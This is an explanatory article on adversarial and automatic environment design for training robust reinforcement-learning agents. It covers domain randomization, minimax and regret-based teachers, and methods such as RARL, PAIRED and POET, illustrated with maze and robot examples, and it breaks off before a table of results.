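# Adversarial environment design for robust reinforcement-learning agents

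## How training environments can be chosen automatically

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a maze on a grid. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is often zero. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into a choice of action. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, which runs until the task ends or a time limit is reached. Most algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so that early rewards count for more. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return.

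That procedure does not ensure that the agent does well in environments it didn't train in. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes nine agents that were each trained on a different number of levels of CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. The test levels came from the same generator, so an agent that scored higher on its training levels than on the test levels had overfit to the training levels. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained in a single environment improved steadily there but kept scoring low on unseen levels.

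Agents can do worse even when their environment becomes easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways that should help a player or at least do no harm. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball moved towards the agent. Agents did worse because they had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. On 15 games, with one change to each, people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms compared, lost more than half its score on 10. The researchers had picked those changes because most agents failed on them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary change would do such damage. But every type of agent also did worse on a wider set of about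 30 changes to 17 games.

An agent can fail in a new maze because it can't find its way, or because it finds its way efficiently to the wrong place. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse can learn to run to that corner whether or not the cheese is there, and still score almost as well in training.

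The obvious remedy is to train in many different environments, but somebody has to choose them. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developer can specify that objects have positions and may lie on top of each other, but may not know how they are typically arranged, and can hardly list every awkward arrangement. They proposed that the developer supply only the environment and the features that can vary, and let an automatic process set those features. They called this problem unsupervised environment design (UED). The process starts with an untrained policy, generates environments to suit it, trains it there, and repeats.

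### An environment with blanks to fill in

Researchers usually model a single environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of sets of states, actions, and observations; a transition function that gives the probability of each next state; an observation function that determines what the agent sees in each state; a reward function; and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent may not know the full state.

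Dennis and colleagues added a set Θ of free parameters to the POMDP and called the result an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. Fixing the parameters at a particular value θ yields an ordinary POMDP, called a level, and the set Θ of all possible settings is the level space. Their definition lets the parameters change at every time step, which suits a simulated robot whose joints are pushed by a changing outside force. More recent work, such as *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), often uses a single θ for each environment, which is simpler.

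The standard example is the maze that Dennis and colleagues built with Minigrid, an open-source package of grid worlds. The grid is 15 × 15 tiles, with a wall around the edge that leaves 13 × 13 = 169 free tiles. One of these holds the agent, another holds the goal, and up to 50 others hold walls. These positions are the environment's free parameters. They allow more than 10⁴⁷ different mazes, so an agent can train on only a tiny fraction of them. In some mazes, walls block every path to the goal. The agent observes a 5 × 5 window of tiles and the direction it faces. Its network has a memory because the agent cannot see the whole maze.

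An agent that reaches the goal receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). It receives 0 if the limit runs out first, according to the description of Minigrid in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019). With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that arrives after 20 steps earns 0.928, and one that arrives on the last step still earns 0.1. Dennis and colleagues tested their trained agents for zero-shot transfer, meaning that the agents had to solve mazes drawn by a person without any further training on those mazes.

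In unsupervised environment design (UED), the agent in training is the student, and the process that chooses or builds its levels is the teacher. Formally, a teacher is a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. It can be a random-number generator or a neural network that builds a maze one piece at a time. The network places the agent, then the goal, then one wall on each of 50 further steps. A wall placed on an occupied tile has no effect.

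How the teacher sets the environment's free parameters can matter a good deal. Dennis and colleagues also tried a version that went through the grid tile by tile, choosing at each of the 169 tiles whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The mazes that students solved with this version had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the first version. They suspect that a tile-by-tile teacher produces mostly impossible mazes before it is trained, and that neither the student nor the teacher can learn from these.

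Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions behind this approach. Developers must be able to train the agent on any level the teacher picks, which in practice usually requires a simulator, and the reward must be reliable on that level, however odd it is.

### Regret on a level

Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ, and B(θ) for the best expected return that any policy can get there. The regret of π on θ is the shortfall:

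Regret(π, θ) = B(θ) − U(π, θ)

In a maze whose shortest route is 20 steps long, with the 250-step limit and no discounting, the best return is 0.928. A student that arrives after 120 steps gets 0.568, so its regret is 0.36. A student that never arrives gets 0, so its regret is 0.928. If the shortest route is 100 steps long, the best return is 0.64, which is also the regret of a student that never arrives. If the goal is walled off, every policy has a return of 0 and a regret of 0. A student that never arrives therefore gets the same return in all three mazes but has a different regret in each.

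Because B(θ) does not depend on the student, any gain in the student's return on a given level lowers its regret by the same amount. The student can therefore reduce its regret by ordinary reinforcement learning. The distinction between return and regret matters when choosing levels.

B(θ) is a demanding benchmark because it comes from the best policy for that one maze, which can walk straight to a goal it has not yet seen. A student that sees only a 5-by-5 window and must handle thousands of mazes cannot do this in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their main analysis by assuming that the policy observes the level.

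Regret has a different meaning in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The learner's cumulative regret is the total payoff it loses, over all rounds, compared with choosing the best option every time. Mistakes made while learning permanently increase this total. Regret in UED measures one policy on one level at one moment and does not include mistakes made earlier in training. Dennis and colleagues trace the bandit literature to work by the statistician Leonard Savage, which is also the source of their own rule.

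Computing regret exactly requires B(θ), and finding B(θ) means solving the level. Practical methods therefore estimate regret, often from quantities that the learning algorithm produces anyway. One of these is the value function V(s), the expected discounted return from state s onwards if the agent keeps to its current policy. Many algorithms train a second network to predict it. The temporal-difference error measures how far that prediction shifts over a single step, from state s to state s′ with reward r:

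δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the student is in a corridor where V is 0.50, turns a corner and sees the goal, and V rises to 0.80. The step brings no reward. With γ = 0.995, the value Dennis and colleagues used, the error is 0.995 × 0.80 − 0.50, or about 0.30. The positive sign means things are going better than predicted. If a student always fails in some maze and its value network correctly predicts 0 there, the error is zero at every step.

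### Three rules for deciding under ignorance

A teacher has to choose levels without knowing which ones the student will face after training. Decision theory studies problems of this form. When the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, the problem is called a decision under risk, and the standard advice is to maximize the expected payoff. When they are unknown, it is called a decision under ignorance, and there are several competing rules. John Milnor compared such rules axiomatically in *Games Against Nature* (1951), and Dennis and colleagues use his names for them.

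Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), gives the example of an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. A small order earns $250 on a cold day, $200 on a warm day and $150 on a hot day. In the same three conditions, a medium order earns $200, $500 and $500, and a large order earns $100, $300 and $750.

The principle of insufficient reason treats all outcomes as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. It goes back to Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which reduces chance to "equally possible" cases, meaning cases we are equally undecided about. With all outcomes weighted equally, the average profits are $200, $400 and $383, so the vendor buys the medium order.

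Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes are $150, $200 and $100, so the choice is again the medium order.

Savage's minimax regret rule picks the order with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most money an order could forgo compared with the best order for the same weather. On a hot day, a small order forgoes $600 and a medium order forgoes $250. A large order never forgoes more than $200, so the rule picks the large order.

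If the small order earned $210 in any weather, each of the three rules would select a different order: maximin the small, insufficient reason the medium, and minimax regret the large.

To carry this over to UED, read policies for orders, levels for weather and return for profit. Each rule then corresponds to a teacher.

| Rule | Teacher | What the chosen policy π achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Domain randomization: draws levels uniformly at random | max over π of [average over θ of U(π, θ)] |
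| Maximin (Wald) | Minimax adversary: picks the level where the student's return is lowest | max over π of [min over θ of U(π, θ)] |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Regret-maximizing adversary: picks the level where the student's regret is highest | min over π of [max over θ of (B(θ) − U(π, θ))] |

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the middle row minimax training, because maximizing the worst return is the same as minimizing the greatest loss. PAIRED, a method introduced by Dennis and colleagues, approximates the bottom row using a second agent.

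All three teachers are commonly described by the score they try to maximize, as in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). Under domain randomization, every level has the same score, so the teacher's choice of levels doesn't depend on the student. The minimax adversary's score is the negative of the student's return, and the regret-maximizing adversary's score is the student's regret.

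The correspondence between rules and teachers extends well beyond these three. One policy totally dominates another if its worst result across all levels beats the other's best. Dennis and colleagues proved, for finite environments and deterministic policies, that if a ranking of policies respects total domination and treats policies with the same guaranteed result as equal, then some teacher produces the same ranking by expected return. The converse also holds. Choosing a teacher therefore amounts to choosing a rule for decisions under ignorance.

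With an adversary as teacher, training becomes a two-player game. If the teacher's payoff is the student's regret and the student's payoff is the negative of that regret, the game is zero-sum, meaning one player gains exactly what the other loses. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Jiang explains that the student's policy at equilibrium is a minimax regret policy. Actual training alternates small updates to neural networks, and Dennis and colleagues concede that learning among several agents may not always converge. The theorem therefore describes training that has reached equilibrium, and experiments are needed to determine how close a real run comes.

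## The case for random variety: domain randomization

A student and an adversary that train against each other may never reach equilibrium, and the guarantee for minimax regret holds only if they do. Domain randomization trains the student without an adversary. Before each episode, a random-number generator draws a level from a distribution the developer fixed in advance, and the student trains on that level by ordinary reinforcement learning. The draws don't depend on the student or on each other, so thousands of simulated copies of the environment can run at once. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which adds extra limbs to a humanoid robot, uses a typical current set-up. It runs 4,096 copies in parallel and normally samples each physical parameter independently at the start of every episode.

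The student maximizes its average return over that fixed distribution. If the distribution is uniform over the whole level space, this is Laplace's rule. Roboticists usually set the distribution by hand, choosing ranges for quantities such as the robot's mass, the floor's friction and the motors' delay.

### The record in robotics

Most of the evidence for domain randomization comes from robotics, because training on a real robot is slow and can damage it, while simulators never match the real machine exactly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) addressed the mismatch between simulated and real camera images. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. This was supervised learning, in which every training image comes with the right answer, not reinforcement learning. For each image they randomized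 the lights, the camera position, the clutter on the table and the colours and patterns of every surface, with no attempt at realism. They reasoned that if the simulated images varied enough, the network would treat a real image as one more variation.

On real webcam images, the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 cm. A robot using them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter. Accuracy depended on the amount and kind of variety in the training images. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell markedly when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 different textures. When they left clutter out of the images, the average error in cluttered scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm.

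At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, applied the idea to a reinforcement-learning policy for a five-fingered hand. A standard solver program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube. In the group's earlier work, engineers had tuned the ranges by hand, going back and forth between simulation and robot. Automatic domain randomization replaced that tuning with the following procedure:

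1. Give every parameter a lower and an upper limit, and set both to the value measured on the real robot, so that training starts in a single environment.
2. Pick one parameter, fix it at one of its limits, and draw the others at random from their current ranges.
3. Record how many goals the policy reaches in an episode there.
4. After enough such episodes, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the limit back.

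Steps 2 to 4 repeat throughout training, alongside episodes with every parameter drawn at random. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 49 to 66 mm. The distribution depends on the student's success, so this procedure counts as a teacher in the UED sense, but it still draws parameters at random within the limits and has no network of its own to train.

The most informative comparison used a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies for about 14 days each, with identical settings except for the distribution of environments. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successes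 and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. Part of this gap arose because the group had changed the hardware without retuning the manual ranges. Even so, their best automatic policy, which trained longer and at larger scale, averaged 32 successes, compared with 18.8 for the earlier project's hand-tuned policy on the earlier hardware.

The best Rubik's cube policy trained for months and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials, it got halfway through a full scramble six times and finished twice. A policy trained with hand-chosen randomization ranges never got halfway. These trials used a cube with sensors that reported its face angles. When the system had to read the angles from camera images, it got halfway twice and never finished.

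Randomization has since become routine. *FADA* (2026), which presents a method for adapting humanoid controllers to a particular robot, describes it as standard in humanoid locomotion and whole-body control. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained walking controllers in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with thousands of environments in parallel. They randomized masses, friction, motor gains and delays, mixed flat and rough ground, and in the hardest setting pushed the simulated robot every one to three seconds. The controllers then ran on two models of physical humanoid robot. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that call software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and motor faults with temporary service errors.

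Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, tested such a policy outside its training ranges. They trained a humanoid to climb onto a box and down again without any sensor to locate the box. In simulation, they varied the box's height between 0.70 and 0.80 m, and the robot's starting position by up to 10 cm and 0.3 radians. On the real robot, every trial that started within those limits succeeded, but trials that started outside them did so only occasionally. The policy tolerated changes in height better, and the robot also climbed a 0.55 m box. A developer can't easily tell in advance which ranges have to be wide.

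In these projects, random variety beat training in one fixed simulator, often by a great deal. None of them trained a teacher that looks for the student's weak points for comparison, so they don't show that random variety beats one. Akkaya and colleagues did include disturbances modelled on earlier work with adversaries, but generated them with random networks. Theory adds little because, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the loss in moving from a randomized simulator to reality assume, at a minimum, that the set of actions is finite, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

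The developer must also think of the right things to vary. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned to walk with stiff ankles. This worked in simulation, but on hardware the robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle, so the researchers had to add rough terrain to the randomization. A better teacher would not have solved this problem, because it too can only choose levels from the space it is given.

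### Structure is rare

Random draws can miss important levels even when the level space contains them. In the 15 × 15 maze, the agent and the goal occupy two of the 169 free tiles. Suppose the generator then places 25 walls at random on the remaining 167, a wall budget that Jiang used in some experiments. Consider one particular row of ten tiles. The chance that its first tile gets a wall is 25/167. If it does, 24 walls remain for 166 tiles, so the chance for the next tile is 24/166, and so on down to 16/158 for the tenth. The chance that all ten get walls is

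(25 × 24 × … × 16) / (167 × 166 × … × 158) ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about once in a billion mazes. Jiang's maze students trained for 250 million steps. Even if each episode had lasted only ten steps, that would make 25 million mazes, and the chance of meeting this wall in any of them is about 2%.

The student doesn't need that exact wall. A straight ten-tile wall fits into the grid in 104 positions, so one appears in roughly one in ten million mazes. A labyrinth needs several long walls in the right arrangement, which is far rarer. Increasing the number of walls to 50 raises the chance of that exact ten-tile wall to about three in a million, but it also closes off the goal more often.

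Short pieces of wall are much more common. By the same arithmetic, about one random maze in a hundred contains a straight wall of five tiles, which is as wide as the student's view. Random mazes therefore give the student practice in stepping around obstacles, but almost none in following a long corridor or backing out of a dead end. This fits the results of Dennis and colleagues, in which students trained on random mazes failed every trial in the hand-drawn labyrinth and maze.

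### Averages tolerate failure

More samples would eventually produce every wall, but they would not change what the student maximizes. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this problem using six policies and five levels, where a score of 75 or more counts as success and 0 as failure.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
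| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Policy A succeeds on every level, but it ranks last under uniform sampling because each of the other policies scores 25 points more than A on four levels and 75 points less on one.

Changing the distribution doesn't help, because no fixed distribution gives policy A the highest average. If the levels have probabilities p₁ to p₅, policy B averages 100 × (1 − p₁), policy C averages 100 × (1 − p₂), and so on. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these five averages add up to 400, so at least one of them must be 80 or more. Policy A always averages 75. A teacher that prefers A therefore has to choose levels based on the policy it is given. For example, a teacher that gave each policy its worst level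 would score A at 75 and all the others at 0.

If the five levels will come up equally often and the scores reflect everything that matters, the developer should prefer 80 to 75. The example is an objection to averaging when nobody knows how often each level will occur, or when a failure does more harm than the score reflects, as when a robot falls on someone. Even the average on a single level can hide failures. An agent that picked one of policies B to F at random before each episode would average 80 on every level but still fail one episode in five.

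A milder form of the problem appears in robots. A single policy that must handle heavy and light bodies, or slippery and rough floors, may learn behaviour that is only passable in each case. *FADA* notes that broad randomization often makes a policy overly conservative, and Sleiman and colleagues kept their randomization ranges moderate because too much variability can make policies either too cautious or too aggressive.

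### When random levels are enough

These weaknesses matter least when the reward is dense, meaning that the student collects some at nearly every step. In the maze, a student that never reaches the goal gets 0 whatever it did on the way, so it learns almost nothing from a level beyond its ability. In the car-racing environment that Jiang used, the student earns 1000/L points for each of the L track segments it visits and loses 0.1 points per step, so a car that leaves the road at the third bend has still learned something from the first two. Robot training usually has dense reward too. Seo and colleagues reward a robot mainly for matching a commanded speed, and the OpenAI hand earned reward whenever the cube moved closer to its target position. Dense reward helps the student learn more from common levels, but it doesn't make rare levels appear more often.

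The number of parameters matters as well. Jiang also trained a simulated two-legged walker on terrain described by eight parameters, such as the height of stairs and the width of pits. If each is drawn independently and uniformly, all eight fall in the upper half of their ranges once in 256 levels on average, so the student regularly meets hard terrain. All eight fall in the top tenth only once in a hundred million levels. Random sampling therefore covers a small parameter space well, except for combinations in which every parameter is near its limit. Dennis and colleagues accept that automatic design may be unnecessary when the developer has an accurate model of the test environment or can easily list the important cases, as in many games.

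Averaging does little harm if one policy can be the best on every level, since maximizing the average then finds such a policy. Memory can bring an agent closer to this by letting it work out which level it is in. Akkaya and colleagues found signs of this in their robot hand. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 4 seconds to flip the cube later in a trial, roughly 1.6 seconds less than on its first attempt. A small network given only the policy's memory could tell with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but it did little better than chance on the cube's weight.

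Very large numbers of samples also help, but their order still matters. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of four widths, and training took longer as the ranges widened. A policy whose ranges grew with its ability learned faster than all of them. Sleiman and colleagues found a similar effect in the choice of starting points. Uniform sampling put too much training into parts of a movement the robot had already mastered and too little into the hard parts, so they sampled parts more often when the robot failed at them more, while giving every part a minimum share. Success rates fell when they removed this feature. Their simulator still drew friction and mass at random.

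## The case for the worst case, and why minimax training builds unsolvable environments

A robot that practises the hard parts of a movement more often still spends some time on the easy parts. Minimax training instead gives the student only the levels on which its return is lowest, with the aim of guaranteeing a minimum return. If v is the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve, a policy that achieves it has an expected return of at least v on every level in the level space. In the earlier example of six policies, policy A has such a guarantee, with a minimum of 75. For this guarantee, the developer must know which levels are possible, but not how likely each one is.

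### Nature as an opponent

Control engineers designed for the worst case before reinforcement-learning researchers did. In H-infinity control, the designer treats nature as the opponent in a zero-sum game and looks for the controller that does best against the most damaging disturbance. The corresponding model in reinforcement learning is the robust Markov decision process, which *ADARL* (2025) credits to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). It replaces the single transition function of an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of them, called the uncertainty set, and the agent maximizes its return under the worst one.

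Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The action's robust value is its worst-case expected value, 0.6 × 10 = 6. Robust Q-learning fills a table with these values, one for each state and action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), robust Q-learning gives exact minimax guarantees for problems small enough to fit in a table, but the developer has to specify the uncertainty set.

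Nobody can list every way in which a walking robot's simulator might be wrong. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating these errors as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference acts like a force on the foot against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every force up to some limit should also withstand many modelling errors.

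Their method, RARL, trains a second network, the adversary, to apply the forces. Both networks observe the robot's state at every time step, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the student's. In UED terms, a level is the whole sequence of forces in an episode. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the student against it by ordinary reinforcement learning.
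2. Hold the student fixed and improve the adversary against it.

The adversary could push only at points the researchers had chosen, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. In a task where the agent balanced a pole on a cart, the adversary learned to push the pole further over when it was already tilting. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath.

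Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without, and compared the best of each. With no disturbance at test time, the adversarially trained policies scored 5,444 against 5,093 on the half-cheetah, a running robot, and 5,854 against 5,418 on a two-legged walker. Scores on the other three tasks were within about 1% of each other. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their performance when the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction. The other policies had trained in a single fixed simulator, so these results don't show that training with an adversary works better than randomly varying the environment.

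The guarantee is also weaker here than in the tabular setting. The survey notes that RARL provides no formal certificate, since a learned adversary may miss the worst force. Even a perfect adversary gives a useful lower bound on performance only if some policy can survive everything the adversary is allowed to do. Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always keep the student from completing the task.

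### One impossible level is enough

In a maze, the adversary doesn't need great strength to do that. It only has to put walls around the goal. The collapse then follows in steps:

1. Every policy gets a return of 0 in a walled-off maze, which is the lowest return the maze environment allows.
2. Because the adversary's score is the negative of the student's return, a walled-off maze gives it 0, the highest score it can get. A maze that the student sometimes solves gives it less.
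3. Training moves the adversary towards walled-off mazes.
4. The student now gets 0 whatever it does. Once its value network predicts 0, every temporal-difference error is zero, so no action looks better than any other and the student has nothing to learn from.
5. Neither side can improve by changing only its own behaviour, so the pair is at a Nash equilibrium.

Better optimization would not help, because the equilibrium itself is useless. Every policy's lowest return is 0, so v is 0 and every policy achieves it, including one that turns on the spot until time runs out. The return is still guaranteed to be at least v, but that only means it won't be negative.

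The adversary doesn't have to wall off the goal completely, because a solvable maze that the student always fails also gives the adversary a score of 0. The minimax score therefore can't distinguish a maze that is too hard for now from one that is impossible. In the experiments of Dennis and colleagues, minimax students learned to solve mazes no more complex than those solved by students trained on random mazes.

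If trying costs something, one impossible level can make the rule choose a bad policy over a good one. Dennis and colleagues give this example, in which a return between 75 and 100 is a success and one between −1 and 0 is a failure:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Success is possible only on level 1, where policy B succeeds. The best possible return on level 2 is 0. Maximin still prefers policy A, because A's lowest return is 0 and B's is −1. It would choose A even if B scored −0.001 on level 2. B has the lower maximum regret, because it never gives up more than 1, while A gives up the full 100 available on level 1. Averaging the two levels equally also favors B, by 49.5 to 0, so in this example training on randomly varied levels does better than training for the worst case.

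Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, built a small grid world with the same flaw. The student stands on a platform surrounded by lava and has 20 steps to find a goal it can't see. Each step costs 1 point, and stepping into the lava costs 15 and ends the episode. The adversary chooses where to put the goal, and may put it in the lava. When it does, a student that searches the platform until time runs out gets −20, whereas one that jumps into the lava at once gets about −15. The minimax student learned to jump, and it would do so even when the goal was a few steps away on solid ground. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

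Dennis and colleagues demonstrated the collapse on the hopper. They trained the student for 100 iterations without an adversary. The adversary could then add a torque to each of the robot's joints at every time step, chosen using only the time step. They limited this torque to a fraction of the student's own strength and raised the fraction from 0.1 to 1.0 over 300 iterations. At full strength the minimax adversary could make the task unsolvable, and it drove the student's reward to zero for the rest of training. Students trained on the same schedule against a regret-maximizing adversary kept learning. Because Dennis and colleagues deliberately left the adversary's strength untuned, the result is evidence against minimax training without a well-chosen limit, but only weak evidence about RARL with the moderate forces that Pinto and colleagues used.

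Lanier and colleagues found the same failure on the hopper, the half-cheetah and a walker, with an adversary that set the distribution of sideways forces on the robot's torso. To compare training objectives close to equilibrium, they used a slower algorithm that builds up a collection of strategies for each side and repeatedly solves the game among them. The minimax adversary consistently chose forces that no student could overcome, and learning failed. Because this happened close to equilibrium, poor optimization is unlikely to explain the failure.

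### Limiting the adversary

The simplest fix is to forbid impossible levels. In RARL the developer caps the adversary's force. In a typical later set-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) limits the adversary's actions to a quarter of the student's range. If the cap is too low, the student stays vulnerable to conditions it will meet, and if it is too high, the student becomes overcautious or learns nothing. The developer can tune a single force limit by trial and error, but Lanier and colleagues point out that this becomes impractical when the adversary controls many coefficients, layouts and events at once. For instance, no cap on the number of walls separates solvable mazes from unsolvable ones, since two walls can close off a goal in a corner.

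Some methods raise the limit gradually. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a small uncertainty set and enlarges it only when the student has made enough progress, whereas the hopper schedule rose regardless of the student's progress. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), which introduced QARL, makes the adversary's choices partly random and reduces the randomness over training. Both methods make the final difficulty easier to reach, but the developer still has to choose one that some policy can survive.

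Other researchers change the adversary's reward so that it no longer gains from hopeless situations. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), zero-sum training produced drivers that did badly on safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary had become too strong for them to recover. Giving the adversary a partly cooperative reward and averaging over its past strategies produced the most robust drivers. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, likewise dropped the strictly zero-sum game to generate environments that are hard but solvable.

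The most recent work of this kind measured what an over-strong adversary does to the training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, sampled the states of a simulated walker during ordinary adversarial training. Many showed it low, badly tilted and barely moving, where it could learn little about running. Their method, RACER, adds a risk term R(s) to the adversary's reward:

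adversary's reward = −(student's reward + R(s))

R(s) grows as the robot's state s crosses thresholds that the researchers set, such as when its torso drops below a certain height. This penalizes the adversary for keeping the robot close to a fall, so it attacks mainly when the robot is stable. On the walker, easing off in risky states gave higher returns and less variation between runs than ignoring risk. Attacking harder in those states gave the worst results of the three.

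RACER's second change keeps the student's two value networks from disagreeing too much. To test the full method, Wu and colleagues froze each finished student and trained a new adversary against it. RACER had the highest average return on all four tasks, for example 300 on the walker against 258 for RARL and 254 for QARL. But on every task its lead over the next best method was smaller than the standard deviation across its own five runs, so the ranking is tentative. The repair also requires someone to decide, for each new robot, which states count as risky. And because the adversary no longer simply minimizes the student's return, an equilibrium of this game no longer guarantees the original floor on that return.

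### Filtering the levels

A teacher can instead propose any level and discard the unsuitable ones. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) does this for a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. POET starts with a flat course, pairs each course with its own agent, and repeats the following steps:

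1. Train each agent on its own course.
2. Pick courses whose agents score at least 200, and make altered copies by randomly changing the obstacles.
3. Discard every copy on which the agent's return is below 50 or above 300.
4. Add the remaining copies with the lowest returns to the collection, up to a fixed number.
5. Try agents from other courses on each course, and replace its agent if another does better.

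Step 4 is a minimax rule, but step 3 restricts it to courses within a band of scores, and the lower limit removes courses that are too hard to learn from. When the researchers trained new agents directly on three of POET's difficult courses, the agents walked up to the first serious obstacle and stood still, which avoided the penalty for falling. Their best scores in five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, whereas POET's own agents scored above 230, the threshold for solving a course.

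The limits of 50 and 300 depend on how this walker earns reward. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, cites them as an example of the hand-made rules that evolutionary methods tend to need. POET also selects for courses unlike those it already has, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) notes that POET's novelty measure would have to be redesigned for each new kind of environment. Each run also took a lot of computation, about 10 days on 256 processor cores.

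The filter measures progress and doesn't test whether a course is solvable. An agent could score more than 50 by walking halfway along a course and stopping safely in front of an impassable gap. The filter also relies on dense reward. In the maze, every failed attempt scores 0, so no band of returns could separate hard mazes from impossible ones.

Lanier and colleagues test solvability more directly. The developer sets a threshold λ, and a level counts as feasible if some policy can get a return of at least λ on it. The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible level and otherwise plays the usual minimax game. This makes the floor on the student's return meaningful again, because the floor covers only levels where a return of λ is possible. In the lava world, with λ set to −10, the student learned to search the platform. On the three simulated robots, the method also had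 the best worst-case return over feasible levels.

Establishing feasibility takes a lot of computation, though, because the method trains a separate policy on every level the adversary proposes and finds those levels by random search. To check the results on each robot, the researchers had to train 7 policies for each of 121 force settings, or 847 in all. People must also still choose the threshold for how well the student must be able to do before a level is worth preparing for.

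### Several adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues addressed a different weakness of minimax training. If an adversary always blows wind from the north at a student robot walking east, the student learns to lean north and may topple when the wind stops or changes direction. A single adversary can't easily represent a strong wind that might come from either side. The researchers therefore trained several adversaries at once and drew one at random for each episode, so that a student that leaned against one would be vulnerable to another.

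Students trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Students trained against three held up in both cases. The researchers then changed the friction of individual body parts in ways that no student had met in training. The average rewards over ten runs were:

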